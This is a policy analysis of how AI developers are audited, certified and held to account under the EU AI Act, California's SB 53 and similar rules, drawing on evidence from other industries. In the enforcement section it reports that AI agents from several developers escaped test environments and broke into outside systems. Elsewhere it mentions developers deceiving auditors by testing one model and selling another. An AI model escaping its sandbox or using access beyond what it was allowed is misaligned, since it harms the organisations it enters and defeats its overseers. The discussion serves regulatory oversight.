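Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. European law required a notified body to assess the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later convicted PIP's founder.

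TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before each visit. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud by showing what silicone the company was buying.

In its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. That rule gave little protection against a company that hid the evidence well. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

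An AI developer could deceive an auditor in a similar way by presenting one version of a model for testing and selling another. An auditor could check for this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's files with one from the version that hospitals run. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows short-notice or unannounced audits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspension, but auditors agree the dates of ordinary audits with the client.

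#### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of faking compliance. Its software used AI agents to gather evidence for audits and write reports, and the company promised results in days instead of weeks or months. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve told the magazine in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. Many wanted reports under SOC 2, a standard for how service companies protect data, or certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the management standard for information security. Large buyers often require one of these before they sign a contract.

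DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them. Delve denied fabricating audit reports. An employee then gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. These remain allegations, and they concern security compliance, not ISO/IEC 42001.

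Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors. None of the 259 reports that covered a period rather than a single date recorded a security incident. How surprising that is depends on how common incidents are, though Cyber Matters calls it close to miraculous. If each company independently had a 5 per cent chance of an incident, the probability of none would be about 2 in a million, but at 1 per cent it would be about 7 per cent. The copied text is more suspicious, especially if the conclusions existed before anyone had examined the companies, as DeepDelver alleges.

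If the allegations are true, customers who relied on the reports may also be legally liable, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to have insurance or similar cover for damage caused by failures in their own duties, but that cover would not give a company the security it lacked.

AI makes this kind of fraud easier, because a language model can write a plausible risk assessment, meeting records and a test report in minutes. Auditors therefore need evidence that is harder to invent, such as original computer logs, interviews with the engineers and a repeat of the test.

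#### Making auditors more independent

The Gujarat reforms could be adapted for AI. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by a regulator or accreditation body, which would assign an auditor at random from those with the right expertise. A second team would then repeat part of the audit at some companies without notice. For the chest X-ray classifier, this team could run the software on a hidden set of X-rays from both hospitals and compare the results with the first audit. A large difference would reduce the first auditor's fee or count against its accreditation.

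Two audit teams should get nearly the same detection rate from the same X-rays, but they may honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment was thorough. Paying them to agree on such judgements would encourage each team to guess what the other will write. It makes more sense to link pay to test results and records that either team can verify, and to let a panel review disagreements about everything else.

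Duflo and colleagues tested their four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which would be enough alone. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the results.

Cost and secrecy would be serious obstacles. Few auditors understand the most capable models, and developers will resist giving a randomly chosen firm access to their training data. The reforms are also easier to impose where the law requires an outside assessment, as it does for the tumour detector. A company that dislikes its assigned auditor can drop a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it cannot sell a medical device in the EU without the required assessment.

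## Who can enforce these duties, and with what penalties?

A certification body can take away a certificate, but only public authorities can fine a developer or order a product off the market. Customers, public buyers and courts can also act against a developer that neglects its management system. The table lists the main routes, from weakest to strongest.

| Route | Who can act? | What must they show? | What follows? |
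|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a certificate | The certification body | The company no longer meets the standard | Suspension, then withdrawal |
| Breach of contract | The customer | The company did not do what the contract requires | Damages, or an end to the contract |
| Exclusion from procurement | A public buyer | The bidder does not meet the conditions of the tender | The company loses the bid |
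| False statements | Consumer regulators, customers or investors | The company misled people about something important | Damages, orders or fines |
| Loss of a legal defence | Whoever is suing | The company did not follow the standard it relies on | The case continues without the defence |
| Fine | A regulator, sometimes through a court | The company broke a legal duty | The company pays |
| Withdrawal of a product | A regulator | The product breaks the law or is dangerous | Sales stop |

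Suppose the maker of the tumour detector skips its own test for each make of scanner, and the detector then misses tumours at one hospital. If the contract only requires the company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company has probably not broken it. The hospital has a much better case if the contract requires a 95 per cent detection rate, or requires the company to follow its own test procedures, but the hospital still has to find out about the skipped test.

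A public hospital could require bidders to hold a particular certificate. EU procurement law generally requires the hospital to accept equivalent certificates, so a company without the one named may be able to offer another.

False statements are often easier to prove than poor safety, because a court can compare what a company said with what it did. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business claims. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their public promises vague, since one that advertises tests on every make of scanner takes a legal risk if it skips them, while one that advertises "a rigorous approach to quality" risks very little.

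### Legal defences for companies that follow a standard

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of AI practices, such as developing a system to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general, who must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem, can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk, which would probably include ISO/IEC 42001.

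A certificate alone is therefore not enough, because the company must also be the one to find the violation. The defence may matter less than it seems, since most of the bans on private companies require intent, and a company that never meant to discriminate has a good argument against liability whether or not it follows a standard.

The defence in Colorado's original AI Act also required a company to find and fix its violation. The state has since repealed that text, so older guides that still list the defence are out of date.

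### Fines and orders

The four main sets of rules differ in who enforces them and how much a violation can cost.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| From when? | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
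| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall | Withdrawal or recall | Civil penalty | Ban on operating without a current disclosure statement |

For most companies, the EU maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with €400 million could pay up to €15 million. Smaller companies that provide high-risk systems face the lower amount instead, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000.

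The American penalties are small by comparison. Most duties in California and New York begin when a developer reaches $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the payment.

#### High-risk systems

If a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to copies that customers already have. If the company does not act, the authority must restrict or ban the system. Giving an authority false or incomplete information is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

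Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market when these duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a tumour detector in July 2028 and does not change its design could avoid them, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

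The AI Office takes over enforcement from national authorities when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices. If a model developer sold a program that ranks job applicants, the AI Office could enter the developer's European premises, copy its records and question its staff. It could also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company cooperated. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

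#### General-purpose models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

The Commission can start by asking the provider for documents. If these are not enough to assess compliance, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the provider to make changes, including safeguards where a test raises serious concern about systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

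The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For high-risk systems, the Act treats intent and negligence only as factors in setting the amount of the fine.

#### California and New York

In both states, the attorney general has to bring a civil case to obtain a penalty. Under SB 53, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance. Such a statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

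Because the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

### What has the EU enforced so far?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked about copyright.

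By then, the AI Office had incidents to look into. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

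The Commission had announced no fine or withdrawal under these powers by early December. In September its spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In another incident, in May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

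#### Do these powers cover models in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing before release protects a company whose unreleased model attacks someone during a test. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no consensus on how its powers apply before a product reaches the market.

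Gori's doubts seem justified on the wording alone if nobody outside the company can use the model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a model that escapes by accident is not obviously being tested in those conditions. The Commission has a good argument based on the duty's purpose, because a duty to manage loss of control would achieve much less if it began only at release. The exemption is much weaker if the model was already on sale.

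Withdrawal is also an awkward remedy for these incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested clarifying which safeguards regulators could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem.

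### A missing, an ignored and a weak plan

Regulators can easily show that a company has no plan. It is harder to show that a company ignored its plan, and very hard to show that the plan was inadequate. The following example applies the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to three hypothetical makers of tumour detectors in 2029.

**Company A** sells its detector without written procedures or technical documentation. Article 83 applies if "technical documentation is not available", so the authority only has to ask for the documents and receive nothing. It then sets a deadline to comply, and if the company misses it, the authority must restrict the detector or take it off the market. The company can also be fined for having no quality management system, and the authority can prove both breaches without understanding neural networks.

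**Company B ignores its plan.** Its procedure requires a separate test for each make of scanner before every release, but it released three versions without running these tests. Article 9 requires the risk management system to be "implemented" as well as documented, so the authority can argue that the company broke the law. To do so, the authority needs the procedure, the release dates and evidence that no one ran the tests. If the company produces test reports, the authority may have to check whether they were written afterwards.

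**Company C follows a weak plan.** Its managers accept a miss rate of up to 15 per cent, and its tumour detector stays within that limit. Article 9 requires the company to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible", so the authority has to show that the company could have done better. A competitor's detector that misses only 8 per cent would help show this. Company C could reply that its own test patients had smaller tumours, or that the competitor's detector raises three times as many false alarms. Experts might have to test both detectors on the same scans, and they could still disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting.

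Article 82 allows the authority to act without proving that the plan was inadequate. If a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. Since Company C has complied, it would have to make the correction but would not be fined under Article 82.

SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 82. It penalises developers that have no framework or ignore the one they have, but a developer that honestly describes a weak approach seems to comply.

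Loose wording can also make it hard to prove that a company ignored its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's own framework to decide who was right.

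### Can regulators get the evidence?

For high-risk systems, national authorities have a right to full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. Under the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

These rights are broad, but they are most useful for records the company has made and kept. Providers must keep their technical and quality management documents for ten years after release. The Act does not expressly require them to keep every checkpoint, or the messages in which engineers discussed raising the weight on missed tumours. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to preserve data and documents, but this only helps if the material still exists.

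A company that builds its detector on someone else's general-purpose model may not have the records an authority needs. In that case, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must supply any relevant information within 30 days.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand any information it needs to assess compliance, as well as access to the model, including its source code. The articles on these models do not expressly allow it to enter a company's premises, whereas the new rules on AI systems do. SB 53 creates no special inspection powers, so California's attorney general has to rely on general powers of investigation. The law does require developers that redact a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

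#### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026) puts the unit at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Either figure amounts to roughly one safety specialist for each provider that received a request in August. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, but each provider can have far more people working on a single model.

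Outside experts can help with this shortage. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists and engineers (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

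In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the Commission to do more of its own checking, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is the right priority for dealing with weak plans, because an official who cannot repeat a company's test can do little except check that its report is complete.

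Many national authorities are less prepared than the AI Office. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, the Commission's list still showed several states without a designated authority (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). The first high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, but national authorities may need most of that time to hire people who can examine training data.

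### Can a company escape by rewriting its framework?

California and New York let developers weaken their frameworks before a release, as long as they publish the change and their reasons on time. Deleting a commitment after the release does not undo a violation, so the attorney general has to prove which version applied on the day of the release.

Because developers must publish their frameworks, journalists and researchers can save copies and compare versions. A self-serving last-minute change would therefore embarrass the developer, though it would not be illegal.

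The AI Act allows the Commission to limit this freedom. While discussing a systemic risk with the Commission, a provider can offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make them legally binding. The provider then can't drop them by editing its framework. For example, the Commission could accept a promise to test new agents only on computers without internet access, and close the case on that condition.

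### Employees as a source of evidence

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a test report is false, or that managers knew about a problem before release. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reports of violations of the AI Act. If an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for a different, justified reason. But the directive works through the national laws of EU states, so it may give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

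SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

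An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This rule gives strong protection to the people it covers, but it may not cover an engineer who notices a falsified result while working on something else. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

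#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

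The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

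The public accounts do not settle who is right. A company can legitimately stop staff from sharing model parameters or customers' data, even with an evaluator it trusts. It could also use a broad confidentiality policy to punish someone who told an evaluator about an embarrassing result. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated similar disclosures before.

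SB 53 might not protect a safety researcher's communications with private evaluators such as METR, even about a serious danger. Its list of protected recipients includes public authorities and people inside the company, but not private evaluators. A researcher who wants the law's protection would therefore do better to report the danger to the attorney general as well.

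## Have management systems reduced harm in other industries?

Regulators can force a company to write and follow a plan, but this protects people only if the company does less harm than it would have without the plan. Researchers have looked for this effect in food processing, toxic chemicals and workplace safety. Most of the larger studies found an improvement, usually a modest one, and some found none.

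*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review of research on the systems firms use to keep within the law, similarly found that firms with certain kinds of system broke fewer rules, but that the effects were "rather modest". Managers' attitudes and company culture also mattered.

### Do certificates make firms safer, or do safe firms get certificates?

If certified factories have fewer injuries than other factories, following the standard may have made them safer, or factories that were already safe may have been more likely to apply for a certificate. Researchers call the second explanation a selection effect. Selection can also hide a standard's benefits if firms with bad safety records seek certificates to reassure their customers.

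A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, a study might compare changes in two groups of similar factories, one of which obtains certificates.

| | Injuries before | Injuries after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certified group | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Uncertified group | 50 | 45 | −5 |

The certified group has 10 fewer injuries than the uncertified group before certification and 17 fewer afterwards. Injuries fall by 5 in the uncertified group, perhaps because everyone bought safer machines, and by 12 in the certified group. The method subtracts the 5 from the 12 to estimate that certification prevented 7 injuries.

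This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. If a new manager applies for a certificate but would have cut injuries without it, the method wrongly attributes the reduction to the certificate. Researchers often reduce this problem by matching each certified firm with a similar uncertified one. But they can match firms only on recorded characteristics, and few datasets include how much a manager cares about safety.

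### Laws that require a plan

When the law requires every firm to have a management system, careless firms have to adopt one too. The main selection problem is then which governments pass such laws, since those governments may also have been putting pressure on industry in other ways.

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants covered by these laws with plants that were not, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The covered plants made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

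This is some of the best evidence for management-based regulation, because the sample is large and the plants did not volunteer. Its main weakness is that the states chose to pass the laws. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm, because plants report their own releases and a pound of a mildly toxic solvent counts as much as a pound of something far more dangerous.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, estimated the effect of a broader group of state programmes. These offered technical advice, workshops, grants and awards, and some states also charged filing fees or penalised plants that failed to report. The study followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and used the programmes' different start dates to separate their effect from national trends. The programmes cut a plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent on average. Because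 they relied heavily on advice and money, this figure is only a rough guide to what a planning duty would achieve.

Bui and Kapon included only plants that had to report in every year of the study. This excluded plants that cut their chemical use so far that they no longer had to report, which could make the programmes look less effective than they were. Bui and Kapon also found that knowledge spread within industries to plants in other states. If a plant in a state without a programme copies a cleaner process from a plant in a state with one, the comparison group also improves, and a simple comparison understates the benefit.

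#### Juice

The study of fruit juice is unusual because it counts people who fell ill. After several outbreaks of food poisoning from juice, including one caused by *E. coli* in 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice processors to adopt HACCP, the hazard-planning system it already applied to seafood. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, applied a difference-in-differences method to official records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 and estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year.

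It is less clear how much of this was due to the plans. Buzby and Crutchfield, two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, describe another FDA rule, finalised in July 1998, that required warning labels on juice that had not been pasteurised or otherwise treated. The labels may have moved customers and producers towards treated juice at about the same time. In the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critic of the HACCP rule who attended an FDA meeting about it argues that the solution was pasteurisation, not HACCP.

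These explanations overlap, since a processor that analyses its hazards may well decide to pasteurise. However, the juice rule also set a performance standard, requiring processors to reduce the most dangerous microbes 100,000-fold. The fall in illness is therefore evidence for a plan combined with a numerical target, and it doesn't show what the plan would have achieved alone.

The FDA expected the rule to cost about $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center. Dividing that by Minor and Parrett's estimates gives roughly $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness prevented. That is high for a mild stomach illness, but *E. coli* can kill, and official records miss many mild cases. Minor and Parrett conclude that the benefits compare favourably with the costs.

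### Voluntary certificates

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied whether ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, helps plants obey the law. Their sample was 3,709 US facilities covered by air pollution rules, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent violating those rules, and estimated that certification reduced it by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

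Plants that seek certificates may differ from those that don't, so the study first modelled which plants seek them, using past violations, inspections, size and other characteristics. It then estimated the certificate's effect, correcting for unmeasured factors that might influence both certification and compliance.

The correction greatly increases the estimated effect. On average, certified plants were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified plants 12.5 per cent, a difference of only about four days a year. The corrected estimate is larger because, under the model, certified plants would have done worse than average without certification. The data give some support for this, since plants that had been in violation about half the time were nearly twice as likely to seek a certificate as plants that had always or never complied.

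The correction also relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by pointing out that US air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, not amounts of pollution. But a plant with higher emissions may also have more equipment that can break down. Another weakness is that a plant certified in late 2001 counts as certified for the whole two years, although it had no certificate for most of that period.

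#### Injuries at work

ISO 9001 is a quality standard, but standardising work might also make it safer. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tested this with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted the standard, but the study found no fall in the total cost of injuries, possibly because the firms prevented mainly minor ones. The adopters also grew faster, which could have kept their total costs up even as injury rates fell.

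To reduce selection bias, Levine and Toffel matched adopters with companies that had been similarly likely to adopt. According to the online appendix to *Quality Management and Job Quality*, they estimated that likelihood partly from each company's injury rates and injury costs over the previous two years. This helped avoid comparing adopters that were already safe with dangerous firms, but a difference in management that had not yet affected injuries could still bias the result.

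The evidence is stronger for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard and the forerunner of today's ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. They found that sites that sought certificates were already safer than comparable sites, and that their injuries and illnesses fell by a further 20 per cent after certification. They used both matching and difference-in-differences to separate the effect of certification from the existing safety gap. Their estimate could still be too high if sites introduced other safety measures when they applied for certification.

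*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification among 211 US manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step spreads quickly to the next.

A Spanish study had less favourable results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey published in 2010 to compare 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones.

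| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The certified companies had a worse record on fatal accidents, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is "only loosely related" to better safety.

The figures for deaths are weak evidence that certification is dangerous. Certificates were more common in industries with worse accident records, so certified companies may have been doing more dangerous work. The averages also appear to give every company equal weight, whatever its size. If so, one death at a company with five employees counts as 200 per 1,000, and six such deaths would more than account for the certified group's average.

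The survey also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether companies became safer after certification. Viswanathan and colleagues followed sites over time, which makes their result more convincing. Even so, the Spanish study gives buyers reason for caution, because a certificate may help the company that holds it and still be a poor way to tell which of two companies is safer.

### When do firms follow through?

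A company can produce the required plans and records without changing how its staff work, which is known as pro forma compliance. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues explain that a company might do this because a certificate reassures customers and regulators that it takes safety seriously, whether or not anyone uses the procedures behind it.

Potoski and Prakash think outside audits help to prevent shirking under ISO 14001. They contrast the standard with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's management programme, which earlier research found had not reduced its members' pollution. The managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that ISO's audits discouraged shirking. The statistics do not test this explanation, though, and the Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable audits can be when the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

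Bui and Kapon's results also suggest that checking matters. Filing fees and penalties for non-reporting had a detectable effect on plants' releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines which US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act improved after promising to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to keep it.

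That last finding seems to conflict with Potoski and Prakash's estimate of a slightly smaller benefit from certification among plants with perfect records than among all plants. A plant with a bad record has more room to improve, but it may also be less willing or able to. The results may differ because a plant has to pass an audit to get an ISO 14001 certificate but not to make a promise.

This research suggests that signing a code or publishing a framework is weak evidence that an AI developer will change its behaviour. Regular inspections of the developer and its competitors would make it more likely to follow through, because a developer that spends a month on extra tests may otherwise lose business to one that skips them.

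### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had a formal safety management system, as the 1992 US rule on chemical safety required. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report in 2007.

Operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. The level gauge showed less than 10 feet and falling while the liquid was rising above 150 feet, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through a vent and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers that managers had allowed too close to the equipment.

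BP's system contained measures that could have prevented this. The site's rules called for a safety review before the restart, but nobody carried it out. Staff had reported faulty instruments, but managers allowed the restart before anyone had repaired them. The investigators also found that staff routinely ticked off safety requirements they had not met.

Pro forma compliance was only part of the problem. Earlier audits and studies had identified serious safety problems at the refinery, but managers did too little about them, too late. In the plan-do-check-act cycle, this was mainly a failure at the "act" step. An AI developer could fail in the same way if its evaluators reported that a model was dangerous and its executives still released it on schedule.

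BP's managers had also relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. Falls and cuts happen often enough to count, but their rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. This limits what the studies of workplace certificates can establish, because certification may reduce injuries by 20 per cent without reducing the risk of a disaster nearly as much.

### What carries over to AI?

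Coglianese and Crum cite the studies of toxic chemicals and juice as evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk, but they warn that good results are "never guaranteed". AI is at least as varied as those industries, but it would also have to resemble them in other ways for anyone to expect the same benefits.

| | Are the hazards known? | Can people count the harm? | How often do accidents happen? | How fast does the technology change? |
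|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | Mostly | Yes, apart from unreported mild cases | Often enough to study | Slowly |
| Chemical plants | Mostly | Releases yes, risk of explosion no | Releases often, explosions rarely | Slowly |
| Workplaces | Mostly | Yes | Often | Usually slowly |
| AI tumour detector | Partly | Yes, with biopsies and follow-up | Often | With each retraining |
| Most capable AI models | Poorly | Only for some harms | Small incidents often, catastrophes not so far | Within months |

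Developing the tumour detector is fairly similar to the work of industries in which management systems have succeeded. Its maker can count missed tumours and find out whether a change helped. Hidden shortcuts, such as the X-ray timestamp, make its hazards harder to list than those of orange juice. Still, it seems reasonable to expect a modest improvement if someone outside the company checks the results.

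A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is an intermediate case. A self-driving test car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but could not classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night, which could have prevented the crash.

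That seems plausible because any experienced reviewer could have thought of a pedestrian in the dark. It would be much harder to list what might go wrong with a general-purpose model that has abilities its developer has not yet discovered. The developer can still plan for surprises, for example by limiting the model's access to other systems during tests. But the studies of juice and toxic chemicals offer little evidence about how well firms manage hazards that nobody has identified.

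AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to learn from experience. Viswanathan and colleagues had two decades of certification records for a standard that changed little. AI developers may replace a model several times before researchers can tell whether a safety practice helped with the first version. They also update models already in use, so an inspector may examine a version that users no longer have.

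Catastrophes are even harder to learn from because they are rare. Suppose 15 developers follow a management standard for ten years without a catastrophe, which gives 150 developer-years of experience. If the risk were 2 per cent per developer per year, and independent between developers, the probability of seeing no catastrophe would be

$$(1-0.02)^{150} \approx 0.05$$

If the 15 developers went ten years without a catastrophe, that would only just rule out an annual risk of 2 per cent per developer at the usual level of statistical confidence. At that rate, there would be a catastrophe about every three years on average. A decade without one therefore could not show that the standard had made the risk acceptably low, or that it had reduced the risk at all.

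### Have AI developers changed what they do?

Developers have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, signed the EU's Code of Practice and published safety frameworks. These are changes in conduct, but a company that complied only on paper would make them too. Better evidence would be that developers now run tests they used to skip, delay models that fail them, or cause fewer harmful incidents.

There is little evidence of this kind. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, published between January 2022 and March 2026. They covered technical controls, human oversight, company governance and record-keeping, and concluded that researchers had argued for most of these mechanisms without measuring their effects.

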